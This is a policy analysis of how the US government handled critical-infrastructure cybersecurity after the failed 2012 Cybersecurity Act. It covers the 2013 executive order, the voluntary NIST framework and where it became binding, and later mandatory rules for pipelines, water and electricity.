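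The conclusion was hardest to defend for water, where GAO had described no duty to fix known weaknesses. Three days after Obama signed the order, *Obama Administration Issues New Cyber Order and New Resilience Directive* (2013), a notice from the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators (ASDWA), predicted that utilities would probably be invited to join a voluntary reporting scheme. AMWA, an association of large water utilities, reported that the EPA's acting water chief encouraged utilities to adopt the NIST framework after it was published. Ten years later, in August 2024, GAO found that the EPA had still not fully evaluated its legal authority over the sector's cybersecurity, although the 2013 order had asked agencies to state exactly what authority they had.

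The case for relying on existing rules was stronger for chemical plants, since DHS already had performance standards that covered cyber sabotage. But by 2012 the department had only begun to approve the plants' security plans, so the rules had not yet been shown to work. The case was weaker for transportation, where GAO had in 2008 found only two federal cybersecurity requirements.

Daniel's announcement also changed the administration's position. After the August 2012 vote, the White House had called the Cybersecurity Act the only comprehensive bill that would have begun to address weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Less than two years later, it said existing rules and voluntary cooperation could do so. The new framework was a reason for more confidence, but it had been out for only three months. Politics may also have mattered, because asking for more authority would have meant going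 back to a Congress that had refused it.

### The incentive studies

The order required DHS, the Treasury and the Commerce Department to recommend incentives for joining the voluntary programme. They had to compare the benefits of each incentive and say whether it would need legislation. The DHS study is dated 12 June 2013, and the other two are dated 6 August.

Rosenzweig was sceptical from the start, because he thought Obama would probably have put strong incentives in the order if they had been available without a new law. Government purchasing was the most promising possibility, because agencies can favour suppliers that meet a security standard. The order required the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to study this separately. But a September 2012 draft had already mentioned defence purchasing, and Rosenzweig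 doubted that another 120 days would produce a workable plan. Some contractors wanted to delay new purchasing rules on cybersecurity until NIST had finished the framework.

According to CIAB, an association of insurance brokers, Daniel later wrote that "the market offers the most effective incentives" for strong security, and that the administration preferred these to federal incentives. This returned policy to where Clinton had started in 1998. Customers and insurers can give a company good reasons to reduce its own losses, but much less reason to prevent losses to outsiders. The order could close that gap only if its threat warnings and technical help were worth enough to the company. The July bill might not have closed the gap either, but it did offer protection from punitive damages.

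### The order compared with the July bill

| Subject | July bill | 2013 order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the most critical infrastructure | Council identifies categories and their owners | DHS keeps a confidential list | Kept |
| Security standards | Each sector proposes voluntary practices | NIST leads work on a common voluntary framework | Kept in another form |
| Threat information for companies | Real-time information for certified owners | Warnings to targeted companies; classified data through a voluntary programme | Kept |
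| Faster security clearances | For certified owners' staff | For infrastructure companies, with listed ones first | Kept |
| Pressure on regulators | Explain to Congress why the practices are not mandatory | Executive agencies report to the president; independent regulators only encouraged | Weakened |
| Proof of compliance | Optional certification, which the Council can revoke | No certification | Lost |
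| Protection from punitive damages | For certified owners | None | Lost |
| Immunity for sharing threat information | For companies, under certain conditions | None | Lost |
| Incident reports | Mandatory for critical owners | No duty to report | Lost |

The order kept most of what the government could do by itself. It left out the legal protections companies wanted and the one duty the July bill would have imposed on them.

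### Reactions

In November 2012, Lieberman told the U.S. Senate that he had urged Obama to issue an executive order if the bill failed, and that the president had a responsibility to act. But he preferred legislation, partly because only Congress could change the laws that kept companies from sharing threat information.

The leaders of the House Intelligence Committee, one from each party, also welcomed the order but said the biggest barriers to better defences "can be fixed only with legislation", according to The Washington Times (2013). Daniel himself said the order could do only so much (Magnuson, *Cybersecurity executive order can only do so much*).

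News of a possible order had alarmed businesses, Magnuson wrote, but the final version caused little controversy. The order avoided the Chamber of Commerce's main complaint about the bill because it gave no agency new power to regulate infrastructure. But it left the Chamber without the information-sharing law it had asked for. Fischer and colleagues described industry's general response as cautiously optimistic in November 2013, and by December 2014 the Congressional Research Service considered it largely positive. By then the White House had announced that agencies did not need new rules, which removed one of industry's main worries.

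The conservative Heritage Foundation objected to bypassing Congress. Its *Congress Should Not Enable Executive Orders on Cybersecurity* warned that regulators might use their existing powers to make voluntary standards mandatory. After Obama signed the order, its *Obama's Cybersecurity Executive Order Falls Short*, which Rosenzweig co-wrote, described sections 8 to 10 as a "regulatory framework". The results of the 2014 review do not support this view for the executive agencies. Independent regulators could still act on their own, as they could before the order.

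The think tank also argued that an order might slow legislation. Congress could decide to wait and see how the order worked, or leave the difficult questions alone because the president had already dealt with the easy ones. Rosenzweig thought this was the more likely outcome, though he also saw a chance that Congress would add the missing legal protections to the order's information-sharing programme. The order's supporters answered that the threat was too urgent to wait for Congress, and that companies would still need a law to protect them when they shared information.

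The House kept pursuing legislation after the failure of the Cybersecurity Act and the release of the order. It passed another information-sharing bill in April 2013, two months after the order, and in July 2014 it passed a bill that would have required NIST to lead efforts similar to its work on the framework. Both bills had controversial provisions.

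## How did the voluntary NIST framework work, and where did it become binding?

The NIST framework gave companies a common list of security goals and a method for choosing among them, but each company set its own targets. The federal government later required its own agencies to use it, and several states gave companies that followed it a defence against some lawsuits. Private infrastructure owners generally remained free to ignore it.

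### How NIST wrote the framework in a year

NIST began by asking companies which security standards they used and how well those standards worked. It published this request for information on 26 February 2013, two weeks after Obama signed the order. It received more than 270 responses, according to NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1*. The responses set the agenda for a three-day workshop in Pittsburgh in May, where participants discussed what was working, where they needed more guidance, and which topics the framework should avoid.

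NIST held five workshops, the first online and the others at universities around the country. It shared what it had learned with participants and used it in the next draft. The 1 July draft was little more than an annotated outline, but by 28 August NIST had a full document. At the September workshop, participants asked NIST to express the framework's goals as outcomes and to explain more clearly how the parts fitted together. After publishing the preliminary version in October, NIST took comments for 45 days and received more than 200. It released version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

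NIST counts more than 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments. The attendee figure probably counts some people more than once, because GAO later identified only 2,082 people who had registered for a workshop or sent comments with contact details. The comment figure presumably includes remarks at workshops and individual points within written submissions, because NIST's two formal requests drew only about 500 submissions. GAO surveyed all 2,082 people in 2015. The 252 who replied were generally satisfied with the process, but GAO cautioned that the others might have answered differently.

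Business groups had fought the July bill, whose standards were also voluntary, but they had good reasons to take part in NIST's process. NIST's director told companies in April 2013 that "the product will only be useful if it's your work product". Under the bill, a federal council could have changed industry's proposals, and regulators would have had to explain to Congress why they had not made the results mandatory. NIST was collecting standards that companies already used, and it had no power to regulate, so it could not make anyone adopt the result. Taking part required little from a company beyond its employees' time.

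A company that skipped the workshops risked later finding its regulator or largest customer relying on a document its competitors had helped write. The 2013 order directed regulators to compare their rules with the framework, and NIST announced the finished version as something regulators and customers could use too. Companies could therefore take part without having changed their minds about federal standards.

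### What the framework contains

NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014) has three parts: a core, tiers and profiles. The core is a list of security outcomes grouped under five functions:

- **Identify:** know which systems the organisation has and what threatens them.
- **Protect:** put safeguards in place.
- **Detect:** notice an attack.
- **Respond:** contain the damage.
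- **Recover:** restore what the attack disrupted.

Each function contains categories, such as access control, and each category contains subcategories, which are specific outcomes such as "Data-at-rest is protected" (data-at-rest is stored data). For each subcategory, NIST listed sections of existing standards that illustrate a way to achieve it.

The four tiers describe how systematically an organisation manages cyber risk. A Tier 1 organisation deals with problems case by case. At Tier 2, managers have approved security practices but may not have made them policy across the organisation. At Tier 3, the whole organisation follows a formal policy and updates it regularly. At Tier 4, it also adapts its defences using past incidents and signs of future ones. NIST did not intend the tiers as grades, and encouraged organisations to move up only when doing so would reduce risk and be cost-effective.

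Profiles are the part that an organisation fills in itself. Its current profile records which outcomes it achieves now, and its target profile records the ones it wants to achieve. The organisation compares the two, ranks the gaps by its own priorities, costs and expected benefits, and decides which to close.

In February 2024, NIST released version 2.0 of the framework, which dropped "critical infrastructure" from the title and addressed organisations of every size and sector (NIST, 2024). It also added a sixth function, govern, which covers leaders' responsibilities, security policy, how much risk the organisation will tolerate, and its dealings with suppliers. In the first version, governance was only a category under identify. The change gave more prominence to decisions that engineers cannot make alone, such as how much to spend. The new core has 106 subcategories, ten of them on suppliers.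 The more detailed advice is online, where NIST can update it more often.

### A profile for Port Ellery Water

Suppose Port Ellery, the hypothetical water utility, decides to use version 2.0. It first chooses what the profile will cover, in this case the treatment plant's control system and the contractor's remote connection. It then gathers its policies, contracts and equipment lists. If the water sector had published a "community profile", a shared set of target outcomes, the utility could start from that. A short version of its own profile might look like this:

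| Function | Outcome in the framework, in brief | Current profile | Target profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Contracts with suppliers include security requirements | The maintenance contract does not mention security | The next contract sets security terms |
| Identify | The organisation keeps a list of its hardware | The list covers office computers only | The list includes every pump and chlorine controller |
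| Protect | Systems authenticate their users | The contractor's technicians share one password | Each technician has an account and a second login check |
| Protect | Networks block unauthorised access | Someone in the office network can reach the pump controls | A device lets data flow only out of the plant |
| Detect | The organisation monitors outside service providers | Nobody reviews the contractor's remote sessions | The system records each session and an employee reviews it |
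| Respond | Staff and outside partners carry out a response plan | The plan covers floods and power cuts | The plan covers cyber attacks and includes the contractor |
| Recover | Staff check backups before restoring from them | Nobody has tested the backups | Staff test them twice a year |

The utility would probably start with separate accounts for the technicians, which are cheap, and put off the network separation until it had the money. It currently fits Tier 1 because it deals with security case by case and knows little about the risks from its supplier. It could reach Tier 3 if it carried out the plan and made these practices formal policy.

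Even a utility with few security staff would find the exercise useful. It would learn that nobody was watching the contractor, and the plant's engineers would have a way to explain the problem to city officials who know nothing about control systems. In 2020, GAO reviewed 12 organisations that used the framework voluntarily, and all of them reported benefits.

### The missing minimum

Port Ellery could also fill in the profile differently. Suppose separating the networks would cost the utility more than it saved, as in the earlier example. Its managers could accept the risk and leave the separation out of the target profile. The current and target profiles would then match on that point, so the utility would have no gap to close. It would have followed NIST's method while leaving its pumps open to an intruder in the office network.

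In 2014 NIST wrote that organisations could determine their own acceptable level of risk, and it listed accepting a risk among the possible responses. Version 2.0 of the framework "does not prescribe outcomes nor how they may be achieved". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, noted the same feature of NIST's voluntary frameworks in *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), and added that their implementation varied across organisations and industries.

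The 2014 version of the framework asked owners to consider effects on people's health and safety and on the environment, and version 2.0 includes understanding the needs of people outside the organisation. A conscientious manager at Port Ellery might therefore count residents' losses when setting the target, but the framework would not require the utility to do so.

The framework's outcomes resemble the February bill's performance requirements, but under the bill DHS would have decided which results an owner had to reach. NIST's outcome on network access does not specify how strong the protection must be or how to test it. The framework also lacked the certification proposed in the July bill, so a company could judge for itself whether it was using the framework well.

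NIST had practical reasons for leaving out a minimum standard. It was writing for banks, dams and hospitals at once, and a single minimum low enough for a small clinic to meet would have been much too low for a nuclear plant. Separate minimums for each sector would have solved that problem, but NIST had no power to enforce them, and many companies would probably have left the workshops if it had tried to write them.

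### The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014

In December 2014, Congress gave NIST's work a legal basis in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act (*Public Law 113–274*, 2014), which authorizes NIST to support the development of voluntary, "industry-led" standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure "on an ongoing basis". A later president could revoke the 2013 order, but only another statute could remove this authority.

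The Act also bars NIST from requiring companies to use particular security solutions or technology products, or telling manufacturers how to design their products. This restriction resembles the technology exemption in the defeated bills. No federal, state, tribal or local agency may use information that companies give NIST for this work to regulate anyone, although existing duties to report to regulators still apply. Companies could therefore describe their weaknesses at later workshops with less fear that a regulator would use this against them.

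Section 3 adds that the Act gives no agency any regulatory authority, and section 4 authorises no additional money. Congress asked GAO to study how far infrastructure sectors had adopted the standards. In December 2015 GAO reported that DHS had no measures of whether its promotion of the framework was working.

The Act kept NIST's own role voluntary and protected the information that companies shared with NIST. But regulators could still make parts of the published framework mandatory where other laws gave them the power to do so.

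### Federal agencies in 2017

*Executive Order 13800*, which President Trump signed on 11 May 2017, made the framework mandatory for federal agencies. Each agency head had to start using it immediately to manage the agency's cyber risk. Within 90 days, the agency had to report which risks it had reduced, which it had accepted (including any unfixed weaknesses) and why, and how it planned to implement the framework.

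DHS and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then had to judge whether these choices were sufficient for the government as a whole. OMB had 60 days after receiving the reports to send the president their verdict and a plan to fix any shortcomings. For federal agencies, this supplied much of what the framework lacked, because an agency could still accept a risk but had to tell someone outside the agency, who could disagree.

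The order drew on an existing system of oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service, it restated a duty that agency heads already had under the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) and went further. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, explains how officials had already built the framework into that system. Each agency had a chief information officer responsible for security and an inspector general who audited its security programme every year. In 2016 OMB and DHS reorganised the audit questions around the framework's five functions, so agencies had to describe their security in NIST's terms a year before Trump told them to use the framework.

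Liu thinks the main pressure came from the budget, since agencies that did badly risked having OMB flag or cut their requests for technology spending. The order itself told OMB to plan for agencies' unmet budget needs, which might have meant more money for an agency with poor security, and it did not threaten cuts. OMB's control over spending requests could still have worried agency heads, but they also had a direct order from the president.

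Trump's order required much less of private owners. It told agencies to find ways to support the companies on DHS's confidential list of the riskiest infrastructure, ask those companies what would help, and report to the president every year. It also called for a report on whether federal policy did enough to promote disclosure of how infrastructure companies, especially publicly traded ones, managed cyber risk. Such disclosure might have let investors press companies to improve, but the order did not require it.

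### Contracts, lawsuits and public promises

A customer can demand security measures that no regulator has the power to impose. NIST suggested in 2014 that organisations use a target profile to tell suppliers what they expected. Port Ellery could put the relevant parts of its profile into the maintenance contract, which would legally oblige the contractor to meet them, although the utility itself would still have no duty to use the framework.

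The federal government can do the same on a much larger scale because it buys so much. Liu writes that procurement regulations required government contractors to follow the framework, and that other companies came to treat it as their default because federal audits and budgets relied on it. Liu names no regulation and gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how many companies this affected or how much they had to do. NIST says governments have also mandated the framework in grants, legislation and regulations. Purchasing rules and grant conditions can bind a private company without a new regulator, but the company can avoid them by refusing the contract or grant.

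Several states, including Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah, offered legal protection instead. According to Liu, the laws give organisations an "affirmative defense" in data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes match recognised standards such as the framework. An affirmative defence lets a defendant defeat a claim by proving some further fact, even if the plaintiff's account is true. These "safe harbour" laws offer an incentive similar to the July bill's protection from punitive damages.

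These laws reward companies for following the framework but do not require it. The incentive is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A defence in data-breach cases might help Port Ellery if hackers stole its customers' bank details, but probably not if they wrecked the pumps and residents sued over the loss of water. And because the framework sets no minimum, companies can choose their own targets, so a court may have to decide whether weak targets still count as following it.

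A company can also bind itself by making public promises. NTIA reports that over twenty years the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought dozens of cases over data security or privacy. In some, it accused companies of deception because they had promised reasonable or industry-standard protection and failed to provide it. It obtained court orders that required companies to set up proper security programmes and often to undergo outside audits. A company that falsely advertised its use of the NIST framework could presumably face the same charge. But this risk gives a cautious company a reason to say little about its security. The FTC's cases also deal with broken promises to consumers and careless handling of data, and don't protect cities from blackouts.

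### Did soft law become hard law?

Liu presents the framework as voluntary guidance, or "soft law", that grew into "hard law", meaning binding rules that are difficult to change and can be enforced through courts or penalties. Liu wants AI policy to follow a similar course and writes that this method "has been proven to work in the past".

Federal agencies provide the best evidence for this claim. The framework was voluntary guidance for them in 2014 and became a presidential requirement in 2017. The voluntary years probably made the change easier, because by 2017 NIST had finished the framework, many organisations had tried it, and inspectors general had begun auditing agencies against it. If Obama had ordered agencies to adopt an untested framework in 2013, they might have spent longer arguing over what it meant.

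But the 2017 order does not fit Liu's definition of hard law very well. Another president could revoke it, and under its final section it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. Liu accepts that executive orders and OMB memos fall between soft and hard law and are easy to cancel. The state laws are statutes, but companies can choose to forgo the defence. The 2014 federal statute gave NIST's work a more durable legal basis but kept the standards voluntary.

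Liu also concedes that the framework became mandatory only for "entities the executive branch already controls" and is still voluntary for private critical infrastructure as a whole. This is a large concession, because Obama had ordered NIST to write the framework for infrastructure owners, such as power companies and water utilities. Trump made it binding on federal departments, which a president could have ordered to improve their security at any time.

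Obama issued the executive order after the Senate had twice blocked a bill with flexible standards. Liu writes that the government turned to an order because no legislation was fast and flexible enough, which leaves out the main obstacle, the Senate's opposition. The success of the voluntary framework did not remove the disagreements that had defeated the bill.

Liu's explanation of why the framework spread is more convincing than the claim that it became hard law. Liu compares the framework with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, voluntary principles that the Obama administration published in 2012 and hoped to turn into law. The administration drafted a bill in 2015, but industry called it a barrier to innovation, privacy advocates objected to its loopholes and its effect on stronger state laws, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu argues that the government could not impose the principles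 without legislation because it was not Facebook's customer and did not pay for Google's computers. It makes sense that voluntary standards would become binding first where the government already controls the money, although two cases can't prove this and privacy was a more divisive subject.

By that reasoning, most private infrastructure owners are in a similar position to the one Facebook and Google were in. A defence contractor that runs a power plant might have to accept federal security terms to keep its contracts. Port Ellery sells water to its own residents, so unless it wanted a federal grant with security conditions, the federal government would need a law to make it separate its networks.

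## Did voluntary standards protect critical infrastructure?

The federal government seldom found out who was using the NIST framework, so it can't say how much safer the framework made most infrastructure. There is better evidence from pipelines and water systems, where attackers got in through basic weaknesses that existing guidance covered. In both sectors, agencies tried to replace the voluntary guidance with mandatory rules.

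### Who used the framework?

In 2018, four years after NIST published the framework, GAO found that none of the nine sector agencies had measured its use. The sector coordinating councils had no figures either, since they generally did not collect information about their members' security. GAO reported that by February 2020 two agencies had a method for measuring use and two more were developing one. By November 2021 GAO could find figures on use for only three of the 16 sectors, and evidence of improvement in only two.

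In two of the three sectors with figures, the government had made security standards compulsory. The Defense Department reviewed its contracts, excluding those for off-the-shelf products, and found that about 95 percent had a clause requiring NIST security standards that the department had matched to the framework. The clause shows only that contractors promised to meet the standards, and the department's inspector general reported in 2019 that officials did not consistently check whether they had. In the government facilities sector, Trump's 2017 order required federal agencies to use the framework. A year later, OMB and DHS judged 71 of 96 agencies to be at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted parts of the framework.

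Only the water sector had figures on voluntary use. The EPA offered utilities technical assessments, and by October 2021 it had determined that 146 of the 264 eligible utilities had adopted the framework. These utilities reported carrying out 38 percent of the security activities the EPA asked about at their first assessment, and 50 percent after two follow-ups. This was useful progress, but the EPA had no comparison group, so it could not tell how much the utilities would have improved without the framework. The utilities had also asked for help, so they were probably more interested in security than most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems.

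Agencies gathered weaker evidence on other sectors, some of it after the 2022 review:

| Sector | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | In a poll of experts at 77 companies, 71 percent of respondents reported using the framework, usually alongside an Energy Department model | Too few companies to represent the sector |
| Information technology | 63 of 100 small and medium-sized businesses used it | The sector has thousands of businesses |
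| Health care | Hospitals in a survey had adopted 70.7 percent of the framework | Covers only hospitals that replied |
| Defence | Companies that repeated an assessment improved their practices by an average of 42 percent | Covers only companies that came back |
| Food and agriculture | Unknown as of January 2025 | Companies were unwilling to share information |
| Finance | No sector-wide figure as of February 2025 | The Treasury cannot make banks answer |

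Nearly all the figures come from organisations that chose to take part. The figures also measure use of the framework, not protection against attack. A company sets its own targets, so it can report full use and still leave a serious weakness unfixed.

CISA had a more objective measure. Among organisations enrolled in its scanning service, the average number of software flaws that attackers were known to exploit fell between April 2022 and June 2023. But the service warns its users about such flaws, and those warnings may explain the fall better than the framework does.

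Some companies lacked the money or skilled staff to adopt the framework, some already had other security rules to follow, and some had more urgent problems. Treasury officials told GAO that financial companies concentrate on what their regulators require and were unlikely to adopt the framework unless regulators demanded it. This suggests that a voluntary standard has little influence on companies that are busy complying with compulsory ones, though it doesn't mean that banks were insecure.

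The agencies knew so little partly because the programme lacked the July bill's certification scheme, which left them without even a list of the companies taking part.

The government still did not know how widely organisations used recommended defences when ransomware, software that locks a victim's data or systems until the victim pays, became a major threat. The FBI counted 870 critical infrastructure organisations hit by ransomware in 2022, in 14 of the 16 sectors. In January 2024 GAO examined four of the hardest-hit sectors and called their use of recommended defences "largely unknown". The Department of Health and Human Services later analysed answers from health-care organisations that used its self-assessment tool and saw a generally positive trend. As of June 2026 the Energy Department had still not measured the energy sector's use of these defences.

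The Department of Transportation refused to survey companies. It argued that a survey would provide only a snapshot, and that it could not verify information companies gave voluntarily. Both points are true, but they also describe the weakness of the voluntary system. GAO replied that even a snapshot would give the department a baseline.

### Colonial Pipeline

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of DHS, oversees pipeline security. Before 2021 it issued voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines and did not track which companies followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). Critics complained that TSA couldn't enforce the guidelines and that companies applied them unevenly.

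On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide infected Colonial Pipeline's office systems with ransomware. Colonial shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline serving the East Coast to keep the attack from spreading to the pipeline's controls. The shutdown lasted about a week and led to regional gasoline shortages. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told senators in June that the attackers had entered through an old remote-access account that required only a password.

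The attack clearly caused the kind of losses to outsiders that the February bill's supporters had worried about. Colonial lost revenue and paid the ransom, and drivers across several states also couldn't find fuel.

NIST's 2014 framework already listed control of remote access as a security outcome, so Colonial had the guidance to recognize that an unused account was dangerous, but that guidance did not ensure that anyone would find the account and close it. A compulsory standard with inspections would have made this more likely, though companies under compulsory standards also overlook old accounts. One attack on one company is weak evidence of how well the other pipeline operators had followed the guidelines, and TSA had no records that could settle the question.

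The attack also undermined the White House's 2014 conclusion that existing rules and voluntary partnerships were enough. DHS had covered transportation in that review. Seven years later, within weeks of the attack, DHS decided that pipelines needed binding requirements.

### Emergency rules for pipelines

TSA could act without new legislation. The 2001 law that created it let it issue security directives in an emergency and skip the usual public comment period. Together, the directives it issued in May and July 2021 required critical pipeline operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, assess their weaknesses and adopt specific defences.

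Operators objected mainly to the July directive, saying that its requirements were too prescriptive, its deadlines too short, and some of its measures better suited to office computers than to pipeline controls. An office can restart a computer to install a security update, but restarting a control system may interrupt the flow of fuel or create a safety risk. Federal officials were now prescribing particular defences, as Ridge had warned in 2012 that they would.

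In July 2022, TSA revised its pipeline directive to specify results and let each operator propose how to achieve them in a plan for TSA to approve. PubKGroup's *TSA Transitions To Results-Based Approach in Revised Pipeline Cybersecurity Directive* attributed the change to industry feedback in its headline. Among the required results, operators had to separate their networks well enough for pipelines to keep running safely if attackers got into the office systems. This addressed the problem that had made Colonial shut down.

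The revised directive closely resembled the performance requirements in the February bill. Ridge was right about TSA's first attempt, but the revision weakens his broader claim that flexible federal requirements become rigid in practice, because here a rigid rule became flexible after a year of complaints. The voluntary system may have contributed to the poor first version, because TSA wrote its rules during a crisis and had little experience regulating pipeline cybersecurity.

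TSA later issued directives for railways too. As of November 2024, GAO counted five directives that TSA had issued, revised and extended for pipelines and rail. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 20 since the first two, presumably because it includes revised versions. Shutdowns as large as Colonial's are too rare for their number to show whether the directives worked.

### The permanent rule

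In November 2024 TSA proposed replacing emergency directives with a permanent regulation, and described the proposal as a continuation of its collaboration with industry (TSA 2024). The regulation would cover 115 pipeline systems, 73 freight railways, 34 passenger railways and public transport agencies, and 71 bus operators, though bus operators would mostly just have to report incidents.

The higher-risk pipeline and rail operators would have three main duties:

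- compare their security each year with a target profile based on the NIST framework;
- follow a TSA-approved plan that named the people responsible and set out measures to protect systems, detect attacks and recover from them;
- schedule regular assessments by independent assessors and report the results annually.

Under the rule, unlike the framework, TSA would set minimum outcomes for pipeline operators and could reject their plans. An operator therefore could not simply leave network separation out of its target profile, as Port Ellery's managers could.

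The rule would cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $730,000 a year for each operator, although a large pipeline company would pay far more than a bus company. TSA expects the rule to make networks harder to break into and to speed up recovery, but it has not yet demonstrated either benefit.

Companies also worried about giving the government a detailed account of their weaknesses. *TSA official* (Livesay, 2024) reports that, according to TSA's surface policy chief, this concern played a key role in shaping what companies would have to submit. The concern was reasonable, because an agency's files on the defences of 115 pipeline systems would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

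The comment period closed in February 2025, two weeks after Trump returned to office. TSA had still not issued the final rule by June 2026. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) listed three actions that TSA planned for that fiscal year, on identity cards, drones and the vetting of transport workers, but did not include the pipeline rule. Five years after the Colonial attack, TSA's requirements for pipelines still rested on temporary directives.

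### The EPA's attempt to regulate water

In its National Cybersecurity Strategy, published on 2 March 2023, the Biden administration credited voluntary standards with meaningful improvements but concluded that, without mandatory requirements, the results had been inadequate and inconsistent. Like Lieberman in 2012, it thought the market often put infrastructure owners who invested in security at a disadvantage. It planned to set minimum requirements under agencies' existing powers and to ask Congress for new powers where those fell short.

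The EPA tried to do this for drinking water the next day. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, state inspectors regularly conduct "sanitary surveys" of public water systems, in which they check the equipment and how the utility operates it. If they find a significant deficiency, the utility has to correct it. In a memo, the EPA told states that this equipment included the computers that control pumps and treatment, so inspectors had to evaluate the cybersecurity of those computers too.

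Under the EPA's memorandum, utilities would have had to fix serious weaknesses. GAO's description of the 2002 water law includes no such duty. At Port Ellery, an inspector who found technicians sharing one password could have treated it as a deficiency. But the EPA had stretched rules about pipes and pumps to cover cybersecurity, which they did not mention. It also called the memorandum an interpretation of existing regulations, which let it skip the public comment period required for a new one.

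Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued the EPA over the memorandum in April 2023. They argued that the agency had imposed new duties without the required procedure or authority, and that states and small utilities would bear the cost. Two trade associations, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, joined the case on the states' side. Another objection was that people trained to inspect wells and treatment tanks might know very little about computer networks. In July a federal appeals court suspended the memorandum while it considered the case, and in October the EPA withdrew it. The court never decided whether the EPA had the authority it claimed.

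The water associations did not oppose every kind of binding standard. The American Water Works Association favoured a system like the one for electricity, in which an industry-run body writes the standards and a federal agency approves and enforces them. Creating such a system for water would need a new law.

In November 2023, a month after the withdrawal, hackers linked to Iran took over an internet-connected controller with a default password at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation, and the attack did not interrupt the water supply. The memorandum probably would not have prevented the attack, because states would have needed years to inspect every system. But an inspector could have found a default password without much technical training, which weakens the argument that sanitary surveys were useless for checking cybersecurity.

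The water sector also provides evidence against relying on a legal duty alone. In 2018 Congress renewed the 2002 law's requirement for risk assessments and emergency plans. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of this requirement. Some still used default passwords. The utilities had certified to the EPA that they had done the work, but many of their assessments were evidently incomplete. The same problem could have arisen under either version of the Cybersecurity Act, since both would have let owners certify their own compliance.

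### Policy since 2025

The Trump administration has put deregulation ahead of the minimum requirements Biden wanted. Under the president's deregulation order, DHS planned 24 deregulatory actions and no regulatory ones for the 2026 fiscal year, although 19 other rules were exempt from the order. The Congressional Research Service thinks the administration's instructions to reduce regulatory burdens could delay and narrow TSA's rule.

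But the administration has not abandoned binding rules altogether. It let a Coast Guard regulation for ports and American-flagged ships take effect in July 2025, six months after Biden's officials published it. By July 2027, ship and port operators must appoint a cybersecurity officer and submit a security plan for approval. On 1 October 2026, the White House was also reviewing a rule that would require infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents under a 2022 law, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

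The administration has also returned to partnerships with industry. CISA set up a body called ANCHOR-CI to expand information sharing and cooperation between companies and the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September*. In February 2026, officials said a new national cyber strategy was coming.

Industry has a stronger complaint about duplication now than it had in 2012. The Coast Guard, TSA and CISA all belong to DHS, yet they have issued or proposed rules that define incidents differently and set different deadlines for reporting them. A pipeline company with a port terminal might have to comply with all three. The Congressional Research Service cautions that nobody knows how many facilities are in this position. Companies told GAO in 2025 that the government had made no progress in aligning its cybersecurity rules.

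The defeat of the February bill may have contributed to this problem. The bill would have put DHS in charge of a single process for all critical sectors. Without it, each agency has used whatever powers it already had, in its own way and usually after something went wrong.

### Electricity's mandatory standards

Large power plants and high-voltage transmission lines have had mandatory cybersecurity standards since before 2012, so they are a natural comparison for pipelines and water systems. The standards are "routinely audited" and backed by penalties, according to Mondaq's *Iran Conflict Spurs CISA Warning For US Critical Infrastructure*. In 2019 a group of utilities agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations.

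The difference mattered in April 2026, when CISA and other federal agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting internet-connected industrial controllers. The targets included energy, water, health care and manufacturing, and some victims reported disrupted operations and financial losses. The warning imposed no duties, but an electricity company that left an insecure connection open could face an audit and a penalty under existing standards. A water utility could generally ignore the advice until an attack occurred.

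The standards therefore give electricity companies a stronger reason to act and give regulators evidence of whether they have. There is much less evidence that the standards reduce attacks or the damage attacks cause. The 127 violations are evidence both for and against mandatory standards, because auditors found weaknesses that a voluntary system might never have revealed, but the companies had let them accumulate despite the standards. GAO found in 2019 that the standards did not fully address the NIST framework, and that regulators had decided which facilities needed the strictest protection without evaluating the risk of a coordinated attack on several smaller ones, so a company could pass an audit and still be exposed to such an attack.

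A simple comparison of sectors would be misleading. Electricity companies can often recover the cost of security from customers through regulated prices, and many have large engineering departments. A small town's water utility may have neither. If electricity companies turned out to be more secure, their extra money and staff might explain the difference just as well as the standards do. Reported incidents are also a poor measure of security, since a sector that must report them will appear to have more.

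A better test would compare similar facilities on either side of the legal threshold, such as substations just large enough to fall under the strictest standards and others just too small. Researchers would need detailed security data on both groups, but the owners of the smaller facilities have less reason to collect it.

### What would have happened if the bill had passed?

We cannot observe how companies would have fared under the Cybersecurity Act, so the attacks since 2012 do not prove that the Senate was wrong to defeat it. Attackers would also have targeted companies that followed the Act. Ransomware became a profitable criminal business over the same period. The Treasury valued ransomware-related incidents at $886 million in 2021, 68 percent more than in 2020, and such a rise could outweigh a real improvement in companies' defences. Successful defences also attract less attention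 than failures, which makes any system of standards look less effective than it is.

The July version of the bill, which the Senate voted on, also relied on voluntary standards. If it had passed, Colonial Pipeline might still have declined certification, just as companies could ignore TSA's guidelines.

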